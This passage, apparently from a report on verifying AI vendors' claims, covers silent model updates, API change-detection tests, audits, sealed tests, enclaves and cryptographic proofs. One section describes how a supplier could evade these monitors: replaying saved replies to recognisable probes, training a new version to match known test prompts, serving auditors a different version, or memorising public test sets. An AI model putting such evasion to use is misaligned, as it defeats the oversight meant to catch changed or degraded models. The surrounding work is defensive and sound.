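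The supplier could still object that its own 90% was an estimate. If it also came from 400 cases, the difference of four points has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so it could be due to chance. A supplier should therefore say how many cases each figure is based on.

The tester's labels may also be at fault. If the question is yes-or-no and the specialists are wrong 5% of the time, independently of the service's errors, then a service with a true accuracy of 90% will agree with them on

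$$0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 86\%$$

of cases, which would explain the entire shortfall. Selective publication can mislead too. If 20 testers each check a true claim in this way, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will wrongly find the service worse than claimed, and that tester has the most interesting result to publish.

More cases and better labels can settle disputes like these only if the supplier has named the population. If it had claimed only "90% accuracy", it could answer any conflicting result by saying that it had measured accuracy on a different group of patients. Both figures could be right, so no test could prove the claim wrong. The supplier also needs to define the metric, as the dispute over how to define sepsis in tests of Epic's model showed.

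### Which model gave the answers

Even a careful re-test can fail if the tester reaches a different model from the one the supplier tested. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) compares hosted AI with ordinary software. Anyone with two copies of a software file can check whether they are identical by comparing their hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. A customer of a hosted service has no file to check, and the supplier can change any part of the service without changing its name.

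Their example is from April 2025, when an OpenAI update made the GPT-4o model too agreeable. OpenAI traced the problem to a change in training and withdrew the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so users couldn't tell which version they had. Researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied.

As a partial remedy, OpenAI included with each response a code called `system_fingerprint`, which identified the configuration behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 by sending the same prompt with the same settings to six model names. The four names that were dated snapshots each returned between 37 and 163 different codes.

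This shows that the code can't confirm a model's identity, but it doesn't show that the snapshots changed. OpenAI has never said exactly what the code covers, and moving a request to a different server might be enough to change it. OpenAI now describes the code as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

### What suppliers publish about versions

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined how much companies disclose about changes to models already in use. They scored nine developers that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The scorecard has 29 questions about versions, release notes, retirement of old models, safety evaluations and support for outside monitoring. Here are some of the results:

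| What the developer does | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives models versioned or dated names | 9 |
| Publishes release notes | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents how to select a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Lists which snapshot each general name leads to | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot in its safety evaluation | 1, in part |
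| Lets outsiders trace a response to the evaluated version | 0 |

The average score was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with eight.

The scores reflect that companies often publish detailed evaluations that outsiders can't connect to the product. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers select snapshots with names like "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the report showing which snapshot produced which result. DeepSeek served a succession of models under the name "deepseek-chat" over 19 months. The company documented these changes, but a customer who saw only the name would have missed them.

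Anthropic came closest to a traceable evaluation. It uses fixed model names, and its report on Claude Opus 4.7 says that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. However, some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards.

The zero in the last row depends on a strict standard. Abraham and Bucknall wanted a way to verify that the model behind an API response is the one that was evaluated, and they did not accept the model name in the response as proof. If a customer trusts that name, Anthropic would probably pass for at least some of its results, but a customer who already trusts the supplier has less need for an outside check.

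Abraham and Bucknall scored seven companies that host other developers' models on four extra questions, and six got three points out of four. Only Together AI disclosed quantisation (storing a model's numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run). Replicate identifies each deployed model by a hash and keeps old versions available, which shows that fixed identifiers are practical. Microsoft's Azure applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so the same request to the same model may get an answer on one and a refusal on the other.

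One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not score independently. Some counts are therefore uncertain, and the paper gives both three and four as the number of developers that document changes in behaviour. Meta's low score may partly reflect restricted access, since its API had a waiting list for part of the study. The scores measure only what companies make public, so a low score isn't evidence that a company changes its models more often.

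### Terms that restrict testing

Outsiders may also need permission to test. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking in their terms of service. Only Cohere does so explicitly, by forbidding use of its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, and could stretch them to cover benchmarking.

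These broader clauses probably don't prevent a hospital from testing a model on its own patients. They matter more to rival companies and to researchers who publish comparisons. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under such a clause, and benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns, according to press reports.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, notify the supplier and have no commercial aim. The last condition could exclude a buyer comparing two products, even though buyers have as good a reason to test as anyone.

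### When a change should count

A supplier can't reasonably publish a new evaluation after every small adjustment, and laws that refer to "substantial" changes rarely say what that means in practice. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers with different consequences:

- A capability trigger applies when scores on a set of benchmarks move by more than a set amount, refusals of harmful requests change significantly, or the model gains a new dangerous ability. The supplier then has to evaluate the system again in full.
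- A drift trigger applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount. The supplier has to update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the supplier changes an instruction, filter, search tool, routing rule or similar part. It has to log the change publicly within a fixed time.

The component trigger would be the most useful one for deployers because they would know when to re-test, and writing a log entry takes the supplier little effort. But an outsider can't see most of the components, so they would have trouble proving that an entry was missing. The drift trigger is easier to enforce because anyone with access to the service can send the same prompts again and compare the answers.

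Abraham and Bucknall don't settle on thresholds. They acknowledge that suppliers might keep a model's behaviour steady on the official prompts while it drifts on others. Changing the official prompts regularly or keeping some secret would reduce this problem.

### Detecting a changed model

For a service that sorts inputs into categories, the simplest way to detect a change is to save some inputs and send them again later. If the classifier hasn't changed, it should give the same answers, so the tester doesn't need to know which answers are correct. If an update changes the answers to 9% of inputs, resending 50 saved inputs will reveal the change about 99% of the time.

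Language models are harder to check because their output is normally partly random. Answers can vary even with the randomness setting (the "temperature") at zero, because other customers' requests on the same server slightly affect the calculations. The tester therefore has to compare distributions of answers rather than single answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a two-sample test. The tester sends about 25 prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, collecting around ten answers to each prompt from each source. Let $k$ be the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word). If $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the trusted copy and $z$ and $z'$ are answers from the API, the distance between the two sources is

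$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Suppose two answers from the same source match at 20 of 50 positions on average, but answers from different sources match at only 17. The distance is $20 + 20 - 34 = 6$. To find out whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles the answers to each prompt into two random groups many times, recalculating the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the sources probably differ.

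In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantisation and for watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. It detected the mildest form of quantisation much less often. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than \$1 per test. Eleven services' answers differed from those of the model Meta had released, some by as much as if the company had substituted another model. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclose this and say they did not share the work with any of the providers before publication.

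The test needs a trusted copy of the model. Anyone with enough computing power can run one for Llama, but not for a closed model like GPT-4o, so there the tester can only compare today's answers with older ones from the same API. This can show that the model has changed since the first test, but not that the first test was run on the model described in the supplier's report. *DiFR* (2025) describes a later test with the same limitation, which takes only one answer per prompt from the API and checks how that answer ranks among the choices of a local copy.

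Some services also report the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities are far more informative than the text. If the probability of a particular first word fell from 60% to 58%, a tester who saw only the words would need more than 9,000 answers from each period to detect the drop reliably. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request a one-token reply, and average the logarithms of the reported probabilities over repeated requests. They then use shuffling, as Gao and colleagues do, to judge whether the averages have changed.

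Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, reported token probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore developed a method that detects model changes from the text alone. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied to come first in the answer, and sends them at the lowest temperature. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, after which the same token appears every time.

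To find such prompts, the tester sends random short inputs three times each and keeps those that get different replies. A later check sends five of these prompts, three times each. If both tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model has a one in four chance of giving the same reply all three times to any one prompt, and about a one in 1,000 chance of doing so for all five. Chauvin and colleagues found suitable prompts for 78% of the 131 services they tried.

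The table compares the cost of hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The last column gives the AUROC for detecting small, deliberate changes to open models. The figure for tied prompts comes from a slightly different set of models and changes.

| Method | Cost per year | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing accuracy on 100 algebra questions | \$332 | 0.88 |
| Two-sample test on answers | \$146 | 0.67 |
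| Tracking token probabilities | \$0.14 | 0.92 |
| Tied prompts | \$2.20 | 0.90 |

These scores don't guarantee reliable alarms, because false alarms add up over thousands of hourly checks. Both teams counted only large changes when they monitored real services, so they may have missed small ones.

The team that tracked probabilities monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per service per year. None were in the 19 OpenAI services it tracked. Those 19 included a GPT-4o snapshot that returned 129 different codes to Ristea and Mavroudis the following year. The two periods don't overlap, but the contrast is another reason not to treat a new code as a new model.

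Most of the 37 changes remain unconfirmed. The team asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. In a separate 23-day study of 53 services, the tied-prompt method found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public release notes, where the company reported redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

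*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests per check. In controlled trials, it detected changes of model, version, software and quantisation at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. With hourly checks, that is a delay of about 18 hours, which is good enough for most purposes.

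### When a change is a loss

All these methods except the algebra questions detect differences without showing whether the answers got worse. On a set of programming tasks, the distance Gao and colleagues measured explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a change at a company called Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed, but there is no evidence that customers got worse answers.

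The best-known dispute about this concerns a 2023 study of ChatGPT by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports their finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. A drop like this doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse at programming. If a model starts putting formatting marks around correct code, the code won't run as returned but will run once someone removes the marks.

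The study was right to treat the change as important, because it would still be a serious problem for a company whose software runs the output directly, though one line of code to remove the marks could fix it. *Test Before You Deploy* also says the fall happened without any version change, but the paper on token probabilities points out that the study compared explicitly different versions. The study is therefore better evidence that updates can break customers' software than that suppliers make updates secretly.

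Infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 made Claude's answers worse. This is a clearer case of degraded service because the company confirmed it, in an account that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet they went undetected for weeks. Part of the trouble was that some requests went to wrongly configured servers, so a customer could have used the right model name throughout and still got worse answers.

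An accuracy test could easily have missed a fault like this. Suppose the affected answers were wrong 30% of the time instead of the usual 10%. With 16% of requests affected, the overall error rate would rise to only 13.2%. A tester would need about 740 labelled cases, all from the affected period, for an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

Testers can combine the two approaches by running a cheap monitor before, during and after a test on 400 labelled cases, to check that the same model answered all of them. A supplier could help by publishing a large sample of the tested model's outputs with its FactSheet, for customers to compare with the answers they get.

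*Test Before You Deploy* proposes that deployers add an automatic gate that blocks a new version until it passes their own tests. This is good practice where the supplier keeps the old version available. The gate can't stop a silent update, because deployers are already using the new version by the time they could test it.

### Tests that a supplier can recognise

Suppliers may also be able to tell when someone is testing them. Vadlamani and colleagues point to two cases from other industries. In the 1990s, the software company Pendragon accused Sun Microsystems of gaming its CaffeineMark speed test. Volkswagen later sold diesel cars that detected emissions tests and polluted less during them.

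A supplier could easily recognise a request for one token in reply to the letter "x", repeated every hour. It could then save the old reply and keep sending it after an update. The paper proposing this method acknowledges this, but argues that sending the saved reply could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would damage the supplier's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

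Suppliers can also block a test without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which ruled out the one-token test there. The test still worked on OpenAI's own API, and OpenAI may have had an ordinary commercial reason for the change.

Ristea and Mavroudis describe a more serious possibility, in which a supplier that knows the test prompts trains a new version to answer them as the old one did. Sending those prompts more often would not reveal the change. A supplier could also give different versions to different accounts, as companies already do when they release an update gradually. An auditor using an account the supplier recognizes therefore can't be sure of getting the same service as other customers.

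Public test data has a similar weakness, because a supplier can train on it. Suppose a service is right on 80% of new cases but has memorised the answers to half of a public test. It will score

$$0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 80\% = 90\%$$

on that test. An outsider who repeats the test will also get 90%, and will seem to confirm a figure that is ten points too high.

The fingerprint supplier invites testing on FVC2002, which the FactSheet also lists among the training data. The supplier says it measured performance on a held-out part, which is normal practice, but an outsider can't tell through the API whether any of the test prints were also used in training.

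New cases solve the problem, at least for the first test. With 400 of them, testing a service whose true accuracy is 80% would typically give a confidence interval of about 76% to 84%, well below the claimed 90%. But the tester has to send the cases to the supplier, which could label them and train on them before the next test. To prevent this, the tester needs new cases each time or a sealed test that hides the cases from the supplier.

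Deployers have an advantage here because they send new cases every day as part of their normal work. A hospital can take a random sample of the scans it has already sent, ask specialists to label them, and compare those labels with the service's answers. The supplier cannot know in advance which scans will be sampled, so it can do well on the sample only by doing well on the hospital's scans in general.

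## Checking the answers with inside access, sealed tests or cryptographic proof

A hospital that tests a service on its own scans learns how well the service works there, but not what happens at the supplier. Several FactSheet questions cover the supplier's side, including whether it monitors for drift, what its periodic tests have found, and how its training data compare with the data customers send. Nobody can tell through an API, for example, whether someone checked 500 outputs last March. An outsider has to see the supplier's records or get evidence that would be hard to produce without doing the work.

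### An auditor reads the records

A buyer or regulator can send an auditor, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. To check a claim about monitoring, the auditor would start with the supplier's written plan, pick dates at random, and ask for the raw records from those days. The auditor can then recalculate the error rates, have other specialists mark some of the same outputs, and check how the supplier responded to each alarm.

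If the supplier skipped its checks on one day in ten, an audit of 30 random dates will find at least one gap about 96% of the time. If it skipped only one day in 100, the same audit will miss the gaps about three times out of four.

An audit can also show that a true answer is weak evidence of performance. In its quarterly spot checks, the fictional fingerprint supplier enrols and tests only "a few people". Suppose that means five people per site. Even if the service wrongly rejected one genuine user in four, it would accept all five on about 24% of visits. The auditor could confirm that every visit took place and still warn the buyer that a good result at one site means little.

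Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a fuller procedure. They borrow a distinction from accounting, where an audit checks a company's statements and assurance also examines the processes that produced them. The assessors first establish who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life. They then put prepared questions to people in every role, from the organisation's leaders to end users and people the system affects. They also examine data, models and test results. Finally, they score the system against a table of good practice, which covers monitoring, and write a report with recommendations.

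Kim and colleagues tried this procedure on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and on a tool that a public agency uses to allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report that the procedure was usable in both organisations and revealed problems specific to each system. The trial is encouraging, but the team was testing its own method, and two systems are too few to show whether different assessors would reach the same scores. The team also doesn't try to prove that better processes lead to better outcomes, so an assessor who finds an excellent monitoring process should still ask for the error rates.

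Some governments are starting to check companies' claims themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. Under the law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies can verify what they disclose. The law covers serious dangers, such as models that break into databases, and wouldn't help a buyer worried about a three-point fall in accuracy. But the same division of work would suit FactSheets, with suppliers answering all the questions and officials checking some of the answers.

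The main expense of an audit is staff time, for both the auditor and the supplier. Its main weakness is that the auditor sees only what the supplier kept. The auditor won't find a failed test that the supplier never recorded, and a supplier with a month's notice can remove incriminating records.

### Sealed tests by a neutral body

A neutral body can run its own tests instead of relying on the supplier's. NIST has done this for fingerprint and face recognition for more than 20 years. In its continuing evaluations, developers build their software to a published interface, encrypt it and send it to NIST. NIST runs the software on its own computers, on images the developers never see, and publishes the error rates for each named submission.

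This would solve several of the problems with the fictional fingerprint service. Software submitted to NIST returns a similarity score for each pair of prints, not just a yes or no, so NIST can calculate the false rejection rate at any false match rate. NIST also runs every developer's software on the same images, so a buyer can compare suppliers directly.

NIST can also test on large datasets that most suppliers could not collect. For a 2019 study of demographic differences in face recognition, it ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. The photographs came from police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more, a result that a supplier might not have volunteered. NIST also reports how well algorithms match photographs taken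 more than 12 years apart, which directly tests one kind of change over time.

Developers can't train on images they never receive, but they can still learn about the test set from repeated scores. NIST limits how often each developer can submit, so the test set stays useful for longer.

The published result applies to the software NIST received. The supplier may sell a different version, and a cloud service adds other parts that can go wrong, such as image compression. The test images also have to resemble the buyer's. NIST's fingerprints come largely from government collections, so good results on them would reassure a lock manufacturer more about ordinary users than about bricklayers using a dusty sensor on a building site.

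The public pays for the laboratory and the labelled images, while the supplier spends little beyond what it takes to package its software. Public funding makes sense for fingerprints because many suppliers do the same job with the same kind of input. It would be harder to justify for the trending-topics service, which few other products resemble.

### Records that nobody can quietly change

Besides their rule against removing test results, Arnold and colleagues thought an auditor should be able to find out which version of a service was running at any past time and how often the supplier had retrained it. They suggested suppliers could post FactSheets automatically to a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite.

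A simpler method is for the supplier to calculate the hash of a test report and send it to an outside time-stamping service or a public log, while keeping the report secret. If an auditor later asks for the report, the supplier hands it over and the auditor recalculates the hash. A match shows that the report existed on the stamped date and hasn't changed since. If each log entry also contains the hash of the previous one, altering or removing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes.

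The supplier has to add a long random number to each report before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider who suspected that the file contained only an error rate could hash every figure from 0% to 100% and see which one matched.

All this costs almost nothing, and it could supply the forecasts that appear to be missing from the trending-topics supplier's year-end record, those for topics that never became popular. If the supplier had posted a hash of its complete forecast file each day, customers could ask for the files in January and count the forecasts that failed.

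However, a time stamp shows only that a report existed by a certain date. The supplier can still stamp an invented figure, or run a test five times and stamp only the best result. If the supplier announces a test schedule, everyone can see when a test is missing. Stamping the test plan beforehand also stops the supplier from choosing an easier pass mark once it knows the score. Neither measure would expose a supplier that made up its data.

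### Trusted hardware

A score is harder to invent if the computer's hardware provides evidence of how it was produced. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. In a process called attestation, the chip uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign a hash of the software in the enclave, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.

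Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use an enclave to test a model without showing the model to the auditor or the questions to the supplier:

1. The supplier and the auditor check the signed hash, to confirm that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
2. The supplier uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted questions and scoring code.
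3. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score.
4. The chip signs a statement linking that score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the code, and the enclave posts the statement to a public log.

Customers can then use the model in an enclave that attaches a similar statement to each answer, which would let them trace the answer to the model version that received the score.

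The prototype was slow. It ran on Amazon enclaves that couldn't use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs large models. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and cost \$5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of \$0.12. That is about 48 times as much. (The paper's introduction gives a factor of 21.7, but its own table shows that this is the cost of using ordinary processors without an enclave.)

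Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed Llama-3.1 model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the less compressed version. They suggest that a supplier could audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with an attestation that one came from the other. That attestation would be genuine, but a 7.5-point gap makes the audited score a poor guide to the deployed model's performance.

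Newer hardware removes most of this overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of NVIDIA's protected GPUs at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can also encrypt the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), so a model too large for one GPU can stay protected.

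*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of this method in which Google loaded its commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model into an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 GPU for outsiders to test. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tested the model on safety prompts that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts. This arrangement is close to a NIST sealed test, except that the supplier doesn't have to hand over its model. It also removes the risk that the supplier will label the test cases and train on them.

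The pilot still required a lot of trust in Google. Some of the software that ran the model was proprietary, and AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all of it. Google also owned the cloud and the services that signed and verified the attestation report. The pilot's setup therefore protects better against an accidental leak of the prompts than against a supplier determined to get them. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review.

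Every enclave also depends on the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack several designs. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the parties can repeat a test on chips from different makers and choose which attestation to believe. But each additional enclave is another place where the model or the questions could leak.

Enclaves might also help answer the FactSheet question about differences between training and usage data. The supplier won't publish its training data and its customers won't publish their usage data, but an enclave could compare the two and release only a signed measure of the difference. Neither the prototype nor the pilot tried this.

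### Cryptographic proofs of a score

A cryptographic proof does the same job without a trusted chip. It relies on the fact that checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Language models spend much of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a supplier claims that $AB = C$, where each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes a billion small multiplications. Instead, the checker can pick a random column $r$ of zeros and ones and test whether

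$$A(Br) = Cr$$

which takes about three million. If $C$ is wrong, the test exposes it at least half the time, so after 20 tries with fresh random columns, a false claim has at most a one in a million chance of surviving. Proof systems for AI use more elaborate checks of this kind, and the best of them also hide the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to test scores. The supplier translates the model into a long list of equations that any correct output must satisfy, then runs the test as usual. For each test case, it produces a proof that weights with a particular hash turn the input into the output. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score. Later, a customer who doubts an answer can demand a proof that the same weights produced it. The supplier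 can answer immediately and produce the proof afterwards.

Producing the proofs takes a lot of computing time. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove a single token from a language model with only 250,000 parameters. At that speed, proving 1,000 one-word answers one after another would take 32 days. Two systems from 2026 are far faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the output of models with about 32 billion parameters on one GPU. The paper also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that works on a model with 401 billion parameters.

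| Method | Model | Time needed | Keeps the weights secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof, South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | Yes |
| Proof, Solberg | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| Proof, FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |
| Enclave without GPU, Schnabl and colleagues | Llama-3.1, 8 billion, compressed | About 100 times longer than on a GPU | Yes |
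| Enclave with GPU, Trask and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size not public | Under 5% longer (NVIDIA's figure) | Yes |

Proving the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions with FlashProve would take about two and a half hours on one GPU if each question fits into 1,024 tokens. By default, each proof covers only one token, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer but not for a discharge summary. An optional setting checks every token of a longer reply, but against a looser standard.

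Solberg's system covers whole replies, including the random choices among possible tokens. Each proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the reply and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, so a test with 1,000 such replies would cost \$64. The proof files would take up about 135 megabytes per reply. The system suits only models whose weights are already public, because about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights.

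The method also reduces accuracy. Ordinary AI arithmetic involves rounding that can vary from run to run, so Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. For Qwen2.5, this version's most likely next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time on a standard text. On two common benchmarks, the whole-number versions of two newer models scored up to 1.7 points below the originals. The supplier has to serve the whole-number version to customers, or the proof will be about a slightly different model from the one they use.

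Suppliers could save money by giving a less complete proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the supplier commit to a record of the model's internal calculations and then reveal randomly chosen parts, which is much faster than a full proof. Such spot checks should work well against a supplier that routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but they offer less certainty about any single answer.

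Even a perfect proof shows only that the stated calculation was done correctly. South and colleagues acknowledge that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the supplier tries 20 test sets and proves its score on the easiest, the score is misleading even though the proof is valid. If the specialists who labelled the test made mistakes, the proof does not correct them. A proof is more useful to a buyer if a neutral body chose the test cases, or if the supplier publicly committed to them before training the model.

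### Checking a claim about the training data

Suppose a supplier says that its training data came evenly from 10,000 clinics but won't hand over the records. An auditor could inspect a random sample, but when some sources are rare, the auditor can learn little from a small sample about how many sources there are or how evenly the data are spread across them. To answer such questions alone, the auditor needs a sample whose size grows almost as fast as the number of possible sources, $N$.

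In an interactive proof, the supplier helps the auditor check a claim, but the auditor doesn't have to trust the supplier. Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum show in *Verifying the Unseen* (2022) that with this help, the auditor can check a broad class of claims, including how many sources there are and how evenly the data are spread, using a sample that grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$. With 100 times as many sources, the auditor needs about ten times as many records.

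The simplest version works like this:

1. The supplier commits to its numbered training records with a single hash, built so that it can later reveal any one record and prove that it was in the original set.
2. It gives the auditor a table with the share of records, $q_i$, that came from each clinic.
3. The auditor picks 1,000 record numbers at random, and the supplier reveals which clinic each of those records came from.
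4. The auditor counts the pairs of records that share a clinic, and compares the count with what the table predicts.

The expected number of matching pairs is

$$\frac{1000 \times 999}{2}\sum_i q_i^2$$

This comes to about 50 pairs if 10,000 clinics contributed equally, and about 100 if only half of them contributed. Chance normally moves the count by around seven to ten, so the auditor can easily tell the two cases apart after seeing fewer than a tenth of the claimed clinics. An uneven table needs further checks, such as repeating the comparison among clinics with similar claimed shares. Once the table has passed, the auditor can calculate the number of clinics or the spread of the data directly from it. Herman and Rothblum's own method is more efficient, because the supplier doesn't have to send the whole table.

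The supplier needs to know the shares almost exactly, which it can for its own records. But it could have written false clinic names on the records before committing to them, and the method would not detect that. An auditor could check for this by phoning some of the clinics.

The supplier also has to show that the model learned from these records and not from others, and researchers are developing proofs of training to do this. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports that proving fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model, takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. This appears to cover a single update. If so, proving 1,000 updates on the largest model would take almost three days, plus the time to commit to the data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) also covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, but its times are sums of measurements on separate operations, so a complete run could take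 longer.

Interactive proofs can also check claims about models. Suppose a service has got worse at a hospital, and the supplier says that retraining would be pointless because no model of the same type could do much better on the hospital's current patients. The hospital can measure the present model's error with a few hundred labelled cases, but it would need many more to find the best possible model on its own. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff prove that for some types of model, checking such a claim could take far less data than finding a good model, while for another type it takes nearly as much. The models in these results are much simpler than the ones companies sell, so the supplier's claim would be hard to check this way today.

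All these methods need data that already exist. An auditor can sample last year's records, and an enclave or a proof can show that the model scored 90% on them, but no method can sample next year's patients. As with the mushroom app, the same evidence is consistent with the service continuing to work and with it failing. A supplier could therefore prove its 90% for 2026 and still have a service that is right only 80% of the time in 2027.
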